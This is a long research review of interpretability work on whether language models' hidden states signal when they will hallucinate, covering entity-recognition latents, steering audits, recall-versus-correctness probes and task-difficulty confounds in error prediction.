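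All of these latents respond to the name, regardless of the question. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for latents whose activity just before the model begins to reply differs between right and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent is most active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It is closer than the name latents to a signal of whether the model can answer a particular question, but the researchers did not test whether it affects the answer.

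### From the base model to the chat model

Latents from a base model can make a chat model decline to answer, even though the base model never learned to decline. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a distinction already present in the base model. Google reports that it included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's training to reduce hallucinations. Such training starts from the base model's weights, so it may be easier to connect an existing signal for unfamiliar names to a new response than to build a detector from nothing.

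A base model would need some other use for the signal. The attention results suggest that it could control how much the model tries to recall. A forum post, *Localising recognition*, traces how GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, recognises pairs of tokens such as "George Bush" and "real estate", and suggests a second use. A network stores far more word pairs than it has neurons, so the pairs interfere with one another. A neuron that responds only to familiar pairs would help the model ignore this interference.

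The post traces recognition to one neuron in the first layer and one attention head that feeds it. The neuron's input rises if the current token often ends a known pair. The attention head compares that token with the one before it. If they match as a pair, the head attends almost entirely to the previous token; otherwise it spreads its attention over about five tokens. Attending to tokens that often begin a known pair raises the neuron's input further, while attending to filler words lowers it, so the total is high when attention is focused and low when it is spread out.

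The post tests this account by using it to generate a list of pairs the model should recognise. The list includes "Tim Cook", "Mexico City" and "Super Bowl", but also "Pope Anna" and "electrical flowers". Such mistakes are expected, because the matching is approximate and training does little to correct pairs that almost never occur. The neuron detects that two words seem to go together, which is far less than knowledge about Tim Cook. GPT-2 Small is also far simpler than current models, whose recognition latents respond in the middle layers.

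### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues give a fuller account of how recognition could control an answer. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, which are similar to SAE latents. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features raise or lower the activity of others. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested its predictions by changing the same features in Haiku itself. They say the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

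The question about the invented Michael Batkin shows how the mechanism works. Several things happen before Haiku writes its first word:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. These are most active in text where an assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information. Since the format alone is enough to activate them, Haiku seems to start out inclined to decline any request.
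2. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate a group of "unknown name" features, which activate the "can't answer" features further.
3. The word "sport" activates features that promote the names of sports.
4. The "can't answer" features have the stronger effect on the output, so Haiku begins with "I apologize".

When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name also activates features specific to him. These activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The sports features then determine Haiku's output, "Basketball".

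On this account, Haiku declines to answer unless recognising the name stops it, so it doesn't need to detect ignorance. That would also explain why Haiku guessed "pickleball" when the researchers removed the chat format, since nothing had activated the tendency to decline.

Experiments that changed the features in Haiku supported much of this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport apparently at random, and its answers included chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. This is the reverse of Gemma, where the unknown-entity latent had a large effect on refusals and the known-entity latent a small one. The researchers also had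 to push the features far beyond their original levels, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A mechanism that responds to names will fail when the model recognises the subject but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues think this explains why Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. When they asked it to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, Haiku replied that it could not do so confidently. In that case, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features they had identified were not.

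For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active, though more weakly. They partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku guessed. When the researchers strongly suppressed the recognition features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

The terms "known answer" and "known entity" can be misleading. The features were active even though Haiku didn't have the answer, so at least some of them must respond to familiarity. Ferrando's labels have the same limitation, because a latent chosen to separate known names from unknown ones won't necessarily separate questions the model can answer from ones it can't. If models decide whether to answer this way, they should be most likely to hallucinate about obscure details of well-known subjects.

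### Steering a behaviour and explaining it

The most serious criticism is that steering as strong as Ferrando's might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this with Ferrando's two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

Che and Li first repeated the original experiments. On 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside for testing, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent with 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400 raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues had found almost 100%, but they identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. The same method gave 92% on the new responses. Che and Li instead used an OpenAI model to label the responses,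 counting one as an answer if it supplied an answer, even if it also expressed doubt. The model's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

On questions about unknown names, the latent's usual value was about 5, and the highest value observed without intervention was 31.7. Steering raised the latent to about 118.

They then set the latent to chosen values on 400 new questions, but only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, higher than about 95% of its natural values, changed abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%. This increase of 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance (plausible range −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49.0%. The 15.5 setting was a strong enough test, because it usually moved the latent by about twice the 4.6 difference between its average values for unknown and known names. The original steering had a larger effect than either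 edit, probably because it also changed every token after the name.

By the same conversion, the strength that Ferrando and colleagues used in their attention experiments would raise the latent by about 28, which is much closer to its natural range. Those results are therefore less open to this objection, but they show a change in attention, not in whether the model abstains.

To test the known-entity latent, Che and Li used pairs of questions that call the same thing by a common name or a rare one, such as "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. It also raised the latent's value. Copying that value from the common-name question into the rare-name one changed accuracy by −0.2 points, whereas copying the entire hidden state from the same position raised it by 10.6 points. The hidden state at the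 end of the name therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but this latent contributes little or none of it.

An edit within the natural range can have a large effect if it targets the right direction. Che and Li showed this with a separate direction for obeying an instruction to refuse. Setting that direction to its average value during refusals raised the model's refusal rate by 29 points.

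### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li also measured how much of the ordinary difference between known and unknown names each latent accounts for. They matched questions about unknown names (c₁) with questions of the same type about known names (c₀). Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the latent's natural values on the two questions, and let Y(c, z) be 1 if the model abstains on question c when the latent has the value z, and 0 if it doesn't. The natural difference in abstention, averaged over all pairs, is

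Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the latent's value from the question about the unknown name into the question about the known one. If the latent is enough to cause abstention, the model should now abstain about as often as it does for unknown names:

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

Removal copies the value the other way. If the model depends on the latent, it should now abstain less on unknown names:

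ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Rescue takes two steps. The researcher edits an earlier layer so that the model abstains less on unknown names, then restores the latent's natural value in a later layer while leaving the first edit in place. If the first edit worked by changing the latent, abstention should return. With Y_U for the result after the first edit and Y_UR for the result after restoration,

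ρ_rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

In each case, 1 means the full effect and 0 means none.

SAE latents are only one way to describe a hidden state, so Che and Li also tested dense directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each is the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a similar direction for right and wrong answers.

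The results for Gemma's dense direction show how the fractions are calculated. Over 148 pairs, the model abstained on 45 questions about known names and 86 about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installation raised abstentions on known names from 45 to 56, so ρ_install = 11/41 = 0.27. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown names from 86 to 61, so ρ_remove = 25/41 = 0.61. For rescue, the earlier edit lowered abstentions on unknown names from 86 to 64 and restoration raised them only to 66, so ρ_rescue = 2/22 = 0.09.

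The table gives all the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Che and Li did not run rescue for the single latents.

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | – |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | – |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
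| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

The best estimates for the single latents are small, and none is clearly different from zero. But with only 148 pairs, the intervals are wide enough that either latent could account for a quarter or even a third of the difference.

The dense directions do better, but in opposite ways in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one is nearly enough to make the model abstain, but removing that value from an unknown name has little effect. This would be expected if several parts of the model signal that a name is unknown and any one of them is enough to cause abstention. In Gemma, removing the value has a large effect and adding it has a much smaller one, as if abstention requires several conditions together. Directions with the same label, "known or unknown", can therefore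 play different roles in different models.

For comparison, Che and Li ran the tests on features that a very small model, Pythia-70M, uses to choose between "is" and "are". These scored about 0.95 on installation, 0.95 on removal and 0.88 on rescue, so the tests can give high scores when a mechanism is well identified. But those scores came from 147 features across six layers, and a single latent is unlikely to match them. A fairer comparison would use a set of familiarity latents.

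### One latent or many

After this audit, it is still true that Ferrando's latents track familiarity and that strong steering with them changes whether the model answers. But there is much less support for the claim that the model ordinarily uses either latent as a switch.

A model may use a latent even if removing it has little effect. Che and Li caution that later parts of a model can compensate for an edit, as earlier studies of attention heads have found. This could make Llama's removal score and the rescue scores in both models too low. Their edits also affect only one token at one layer. Removing the direction that controls obedience to an instruction to refuse lowered refusals by 6 points when done at a single position, and by 45 points when done at every layer and token. The original study's edit to Gemma's weights also acts everywhere and greatly reduced refusals. That is probably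 the best remaining evidence that the model uses the unknown-entity direction, although such a broad change may disturb other computations too.

Other attempts to find the mechanism suggest that recognition is spread over many features. *Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, another forum post, repeats the Jordan and Batkin comparison in the base model and finds no tendency to decline by default, as expected without chat training. It identifies 4,697 features that are active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at twice their natural strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times their natural strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. This is weak evidence about recognition, since some of those features presumably represent Jordan or basketball. Deleting all 4,697 from the Jordan prompt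 lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, but deleting the same number of random features lowered it by 29.

The post also looked for a small core of shared features and found 106 that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented people. Deleting these features lowered the probability by only 1.8 points.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model's best recognition latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to decline. Deleting 200 latents together had a much larger effect than deleting random sets of the same size, but it made the model fabricate more. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, while right answers fell from 8% to none. A group of latents can therefore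 affect whether a model fabricates without offering a way to make it more reliable.

Steering may work better with directions chosen for their effect on the output. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder) extracted directions linked to fabrication about unknown names and used them to change a model's behaviour with little disruption. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 2 2B, a direction that detects invented names is nearly at right angles to the one that produces refusals. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) starts from the choice between answering and abstaining and looks for the attention heads and MLPs that control it.

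## The case that the signal tracks recall or consistency, not correctness

The names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in the text that language models learn from. This association helps a model say correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. In both cases, the model recognises the name and retrieves something closely connected with it. If hidden states reflect this retrieval rather than correctness, a probe will give the two answers similar scores, even though one is wrong.

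The example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). (The paper's version of the correct answer has Obama studying in Chicago, which is a similar error.) The paper argues that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Other researchers think they show how consistently the model gives the same answer. Both usually go with being right, because most of what a model has learned about well-covered subjects is true. A probe could therefore predict correctness well on average and still be nearly useless for spotting confident mistakes.

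### Sorting errors by their cause

To test this, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about people listed in Wikidata, with prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They asked only about each person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Each of these facts has a single answer that is easy to check and hard to guess from the wording of the question.

They then divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, then ran the same prompt again with attention to the name's tokens blocked, so that later positions could not use anything the network had computed there. With the name blocked, the model still has the information that the question asks for somebody's father, but not whose. If the probabilities hardly change, the name contributed little to the answer.

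They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is based on entropy, H, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If P is the set of probabilities from the normal run and Q the set from the blocked run, then

JS(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is zero when the two runs give the same probabilities. It reaches its maximum, log 2, if the normal run puts all its probability on one name and the blocked run puts all of it on another.

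The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. A wrong answer above it is an associated hallucination, which comes from a strong link to the subject, as with Obama's birth in Chicago. A wrong answer below it is an unassociated hallucination. In the researchers' example, a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" despite having learned nothing about her.

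Llama answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. Its errors included 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% were associated. Mistral's figures were similar. The share depends heavily on how well known the subject is, which the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed people, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up nearly a third of all errors about famous people, whom users presumably ask about most.

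Inside Llama, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Their hidden states at the name were about equally large, while those for unassociated errors were up to 5% smaller in the middle layers. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for unassociated errors stayed fairly similar to one another, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25 (1 means the same direction), while the similarity fell to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. This makes sense if information about a particular person pushes each hidden state in its own direction, while the hidden state for an unfamiliar person reflects little except the wording the prompts share.

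### What detectors can separate

Cheang and colleagues next trained probes to tell correct answers from errors, using 1,000 examples of each, and compared them with simpler signals. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each type of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
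| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Page views, which come from outside the model, detected Llama's unassociated errors almost as well as its hidden states did. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones for both models.

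The researchers also tried to train the models to decline questions. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

In the same experiment, after training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 28% of the questions behind associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This less prominent result may be more telling, because Llama declined questions it had confidently gotten wrong almost as often as questions it knew the answers to.

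### How much the labels build in

Part of this separation follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors as unassociated because the name had little influence on them, so any probe that detects the name's influence will tell them apart from most correct answers. They classed errors as associated because the name influenced them more than it influences the average correct answer, so such a probe could hardly separate these errors from correct answers.

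Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their attention results unsurprising. They point out that disturbing the hidden states at the name or the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers alike. But this check is only partly independent, because the name influences the last token mainly through the attention they had used for sorting.

The labels alone do not determine the result, however. Hidden states could have contained a sign of correctness unrelated to how strongly the model was recalling something, and a probe could have found it among the associated errors. The best probe reached only 0.69, so any such sign was weak, at least where the researchers looked. For the last token, they read only the final layer, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer in a similar Llama model was near the middle. The study also covered only two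 fairly small models and four kinds of fact, which is a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general.

### Trained confidence that follows consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten downloadable models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions tracked. The multiple-choice questions had four or ten options and covered university subjects, medicine and arithmetic. A linear probe on each model's last layer produced the prediction before the model answered. Training fitted the probe and also adjusted the model through a small set of added weights.

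Multiple choice allowed the researchers to calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency depends on the probabilities of all the options:

C = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here p is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the options, and M is the number of options. C is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

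Suppose a model gives 95% probability to option B on a four-option question and splits the remaining 5% equally among the other three. Its entropy is 0.253 and log 4 is 1.386, so its consistency is 1 − 0.253/1.386 = 0.82. Its accuracy is 0.95 if B is right and under 0.02 if B is wrong, but its consistency is 0.82 either way, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. A prediction of accuracy based on consistency would be roughly right in the first case and about 80 percentage points too high in the second.

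Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics excluded from training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from a probe, but the improvement appeared for every model and every set of questions.

On medical topics held out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions were close to its actual accuracy when it reliably chose the right option, but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

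Arithmetic gave the opposite result. On the held-out topic, multiplication by a one-digit number, Qwen's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. However, the training questions included one-digit addition and subtraction as well as harder multiplication, so this topic was hardly new. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and university subjects, the models' predictions followed consistency again.

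The same pattern held for individual questions. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the prediction followed consistency instead of accuracy. Models also picked up consistency early in training and learned the accuracy of particular kinds of question only later. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to what an outside observer could learn by watching which topics a model gets wrong.

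A probe on the last layer may just be reading the answer probabilities, which the network computes from that same layer. To test this, the researchers repeated everything with a probe halfway through the network. Its predictions were less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still followed consistency. They mostly stopped following accuracy on arithmetic.

Outside arithmetic, the correlation with consistency was on average only 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy, because the two agree on most questions. The training also changed the models so much that they could no longer answer questions. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns most easily when trained to predict its accuracy, which may differ from what its original hidden states contain.

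Even so, the findings suggest another way to read earlier successes. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), trained on trivia, ranked questions from other subjects fairly well but gave poor probabilities for them, and the question-only probe behaved similarly. Both results would make sense if the part that transfers to new subjects measures how settled the model is on its answer. That measure can rank questions in many subjects, while the success rate at a given level of settledness differs from one subject to the next.

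### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Consistency and correctness usually agree, so the best test of this view is a set of wrong answers that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such errors. They took each model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

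Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models. One, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The lower scores are expected because self-consistent errors have no disagreement to measure.

The probes on hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors, but they were still useful. When trained and tested on the same set of questions, they scored between 0.75 and 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors. When trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse, they still scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Output consistency can't explain the scores on self-consistent errors, because it was at its maximum for all of them. The probes might have been using something other than consistency or correctness, such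 as the type of question, but the result does not fit the strictest form of the consistency view, that hidden states show only consistency.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to error detection. They first built a detector from everything available without hidden states: the question, the answer, the token probabilities, agreement among samples and the model's explicit confidence. They then added the score from a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. When the models had to recall official codes for security weaknesses, it rose by less than 0.005, but most of those errors could be detected from the code itself, so there was little left to gain. The hidden states contained some information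 that the output lacked, but far less than the probes' scores on their own would suggest.

A model's confident errors are also harder to turn into abstentions by steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in three models, uncertain errors turned into abstentions more easily than confident ones at every steering strength and with every direction, even a random one. Confident errors began to change only at strengths that also made the model abstain on questions it had answered correctly. At one strength in Llama, abstention rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors and by 33 on correct answers.

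Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a related pattern in the hidden states of two Gemma models. After a model had answered, Kumaran asked it whether to show its answer to a user or withdraw it. The hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen this request, predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The directions for the two predictions were nearly at right angles. These models may therefore have a signal of correctness alongside a stronger signal of how committed they are to an answer, and a probe that isn't trained carefully could pick up the commitment signal instead.

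### Errors made despite knowing the facts

The recall view predicts that a model can have all the facts it needs, recognise everything in the question, and still get the answer wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They paired scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. In a simple version, a model is asked whether the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. "Special relativity" is so strongly linked to Einstein that the model may choose him despite the "not".

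For each of the 2,925 questions, the researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from four companies, this share ranged from 36 to 80%. The highest shares were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made few errors. No model got both separate questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors, so complete ignorance of the deciding fact explains few of them.

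When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors at all. The models could therefore make the comparison, but they often failed to recall the right fact when two candidates competed. A general bias towards famous names doesn't explain the errors either, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

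These tests covered only the models' answers, so the researchers also ran detectors on Llama 3.1 8B to see whether its hidden states could reveal the errors. Three detectors that used internal states scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and three based on uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58. One of the internal-state detectors followed the design in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which reported scores between 0.90 and 1.00. On the scientist questions, this detector scored 0.65. Aiersilan's benchmarks consist largely of ready-made true and false text, which can differ in style as well as in truth, whereas Hu and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. The same detector scored 0.73 on questions where the model had demonstrably learned both facts.

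In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in simpler questions. They kept questions that a model answered correctly every time under a direct prompt, then reworded the prompt until the model answered incorrectly. Wrong answers given with high certainty made up 9 to 43% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), reports that about 20% of one Mistral model's hallucinations under a particular prompt had a probability above 0.5, even though the model knew the answer.

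To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues steered them towards correct answers. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the researchers had classed as known, and less than 8% on the rest. The researchers also trained probes specifically on confident errors of this kind, but these probes improved on general methods by only 1 to 5%.

### Whether the information is there at all

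Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing from the model, including its hidden states, in which case no probe could recover it.

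Proponents of this view point out that probes for truth often fail on new subjects and that models make errors with high internal confidence. Models that learn to confess deliberate rule-breaking do not learn to confess hallucinations, as one would expect if nothing inside them marks a hallucination as false. Published AUROCs for factual questions also cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method. Well-calibrated confidence doesn't contradict this evidence, because a well-calibrated model can still be poor at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

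One reason to expect such a limit is that training text contains falsehoods and, as Yax and colleagues point out, a model may learn a false statement as firmly as a true one. If every source a model learned from gave the same wrong birth year for someone, nothing in the model could indicate that it was wrong.

But this reasoning applies only to errors that come from false beliefs. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" may well have stored "Honolulu", in which case it has the information needed to catch the mistake. This happened with the Volvo B58 question in *Inside-Out* and in the runs in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* where a probe could recover the right value after a wrong output.

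Shared falsehoods also seem unlikely to explain most consistent errors. If they did, models from different developers should often make the same errors, because they learn from much of the same text. But Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. The Llama model makes fewer errors overall, which partly explains the low overlap, but the result still suggests that many of these errors come from how a particular model learned or retrieved the fact.

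The published AUROCs are also weaker evidence than they appear. One of the main figures that Yona and colleagues cite, an average of 0.79 over thirty combinations of model and task, comes from a method that compares sampled answers, so it shows the limits of consistency as a signal but does not measure what hidden states contain. Yona and colleagues discuss the opposing position, that models do represent truth and researchers need better ways to read it. They doubt it because it would require one representation of truth that works for all kinds of obscure facts, but a detector for a single subject would not need one that general.

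### What a recall signal can still do

A signal that tracks only recall would still catch many errors. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 84% of Llama's mistakes were unassociated, and the best probe detected those with an AUROC of 0.93. Unassociated mistakes would make up a smaller share on questions about famous people, and the probe misses most confident mistakes, which anyone relying on it would need to know. A signal that tracks consistency would also be useful. Yona and colleagues propose that models should tell users how consistently they would give an answer. This depends only on the model's internal state, so a model could report it without being able to judge whether the answer is true.

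Hidden states from a second model can help detect the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues passed each question and answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its scores with those from the first model's probe. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. The gain depends on the second model not sharing the first one's mistakes.

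Models can also learn to track accuracy itself, as Yax and colleagues found with arithmetic, if the training questions closely resemble the ones they will face. For example, a developer who knows that a model will answer questions about eye diseases could train it on labelled questions about eye diseases. In the medical experiment, training questions from eighteen areas of medicine were not similar enough to those on the held-out topics, which included ophthalmology.

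## The case that the signal is not self-knowledge

A probe might predict that a model will fail a mathematics problem because the model has failed to recall a suitable method. It might also predict failure because the hidden state shows that the problem is long and comes from a competition for advanced students. Models often fail such problems, so the prediction would usually be right even if nothing in the network described the network itself. Critics think much of the evidence for self-knowledge could be of this second kind. They add that even a signal that comes from the model's own processing may not represent that processing.

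### What self-knowledge would require

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for self-knowledge. The model must have privileged access to information that nobody could recover from the input alone, and it must have a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another of its own states. The second condition is harder to establish, because a model uses its hidden states for everything it does.

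Most computer programs only compute with the data they store. A program with reflection can also inspect that data, get a description of it, and change its behavior based on that description. Similarly, every layer of a transformer computes with hidden states, but it is not known whether any part of the network also describes them.

Accurate reports alone can't settle whether a model has self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. The rule could reliably detect tampering without monitoring anything. They compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless something else in the system uses it to stand in for temperature.

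A model could represent a fact about itself without having private access to that fact. For example, it might have learned from its training text that language models are bad at long multiplication, which anyone could learn from the same text. Conversely, a trace of failed recall might be private to the model without representing anything as a fact about the model.

Many researchers accept weaker definitions. Some philosophers hold that people find out what they believe indirectly, for instance by considering whether a claim is true. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, count a model as introspective if it predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, under which the model must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that requires no more computation.

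Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's description of its state to be accurate and to change if the state changes. The state must also influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The description must come from an internal representation of the state, so that the model doesn't just turn an impulse to say "love" into the sentence "I am thinking about love". This last requirement is close to the second condition of Singh and colleagues, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for it.

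Privileged access is easier to test, because researchers can compare how well they predict a model's success from its hidden states, from the question, or from another model.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

A predictor can reach a high AUROC without using any information about how the model is handling a question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. A model tried each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, and the predictor ranks these correctly. In another 18, both runs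 are from the same task, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it can't tell a successful run from a failed one on either task.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general rule as

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. It is 0.18 in the Django example but below 0.001 in the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. If a researcher collects only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the pooled score includes no comparisons between attempts at the same question.

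Bulut rebuilt a published probe that, like David's, reads the hidden states after four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty score that ignored the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873.

Other measures of success show the same drop. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a model's certainty about its tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones 80% of the time when the answers were to different questions, but 58% of the time when they were to the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp drop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that probes on the early hidden states of two coding agents averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within a task, although the project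 the code came from could be identified almost perfectly from the same hidden states.

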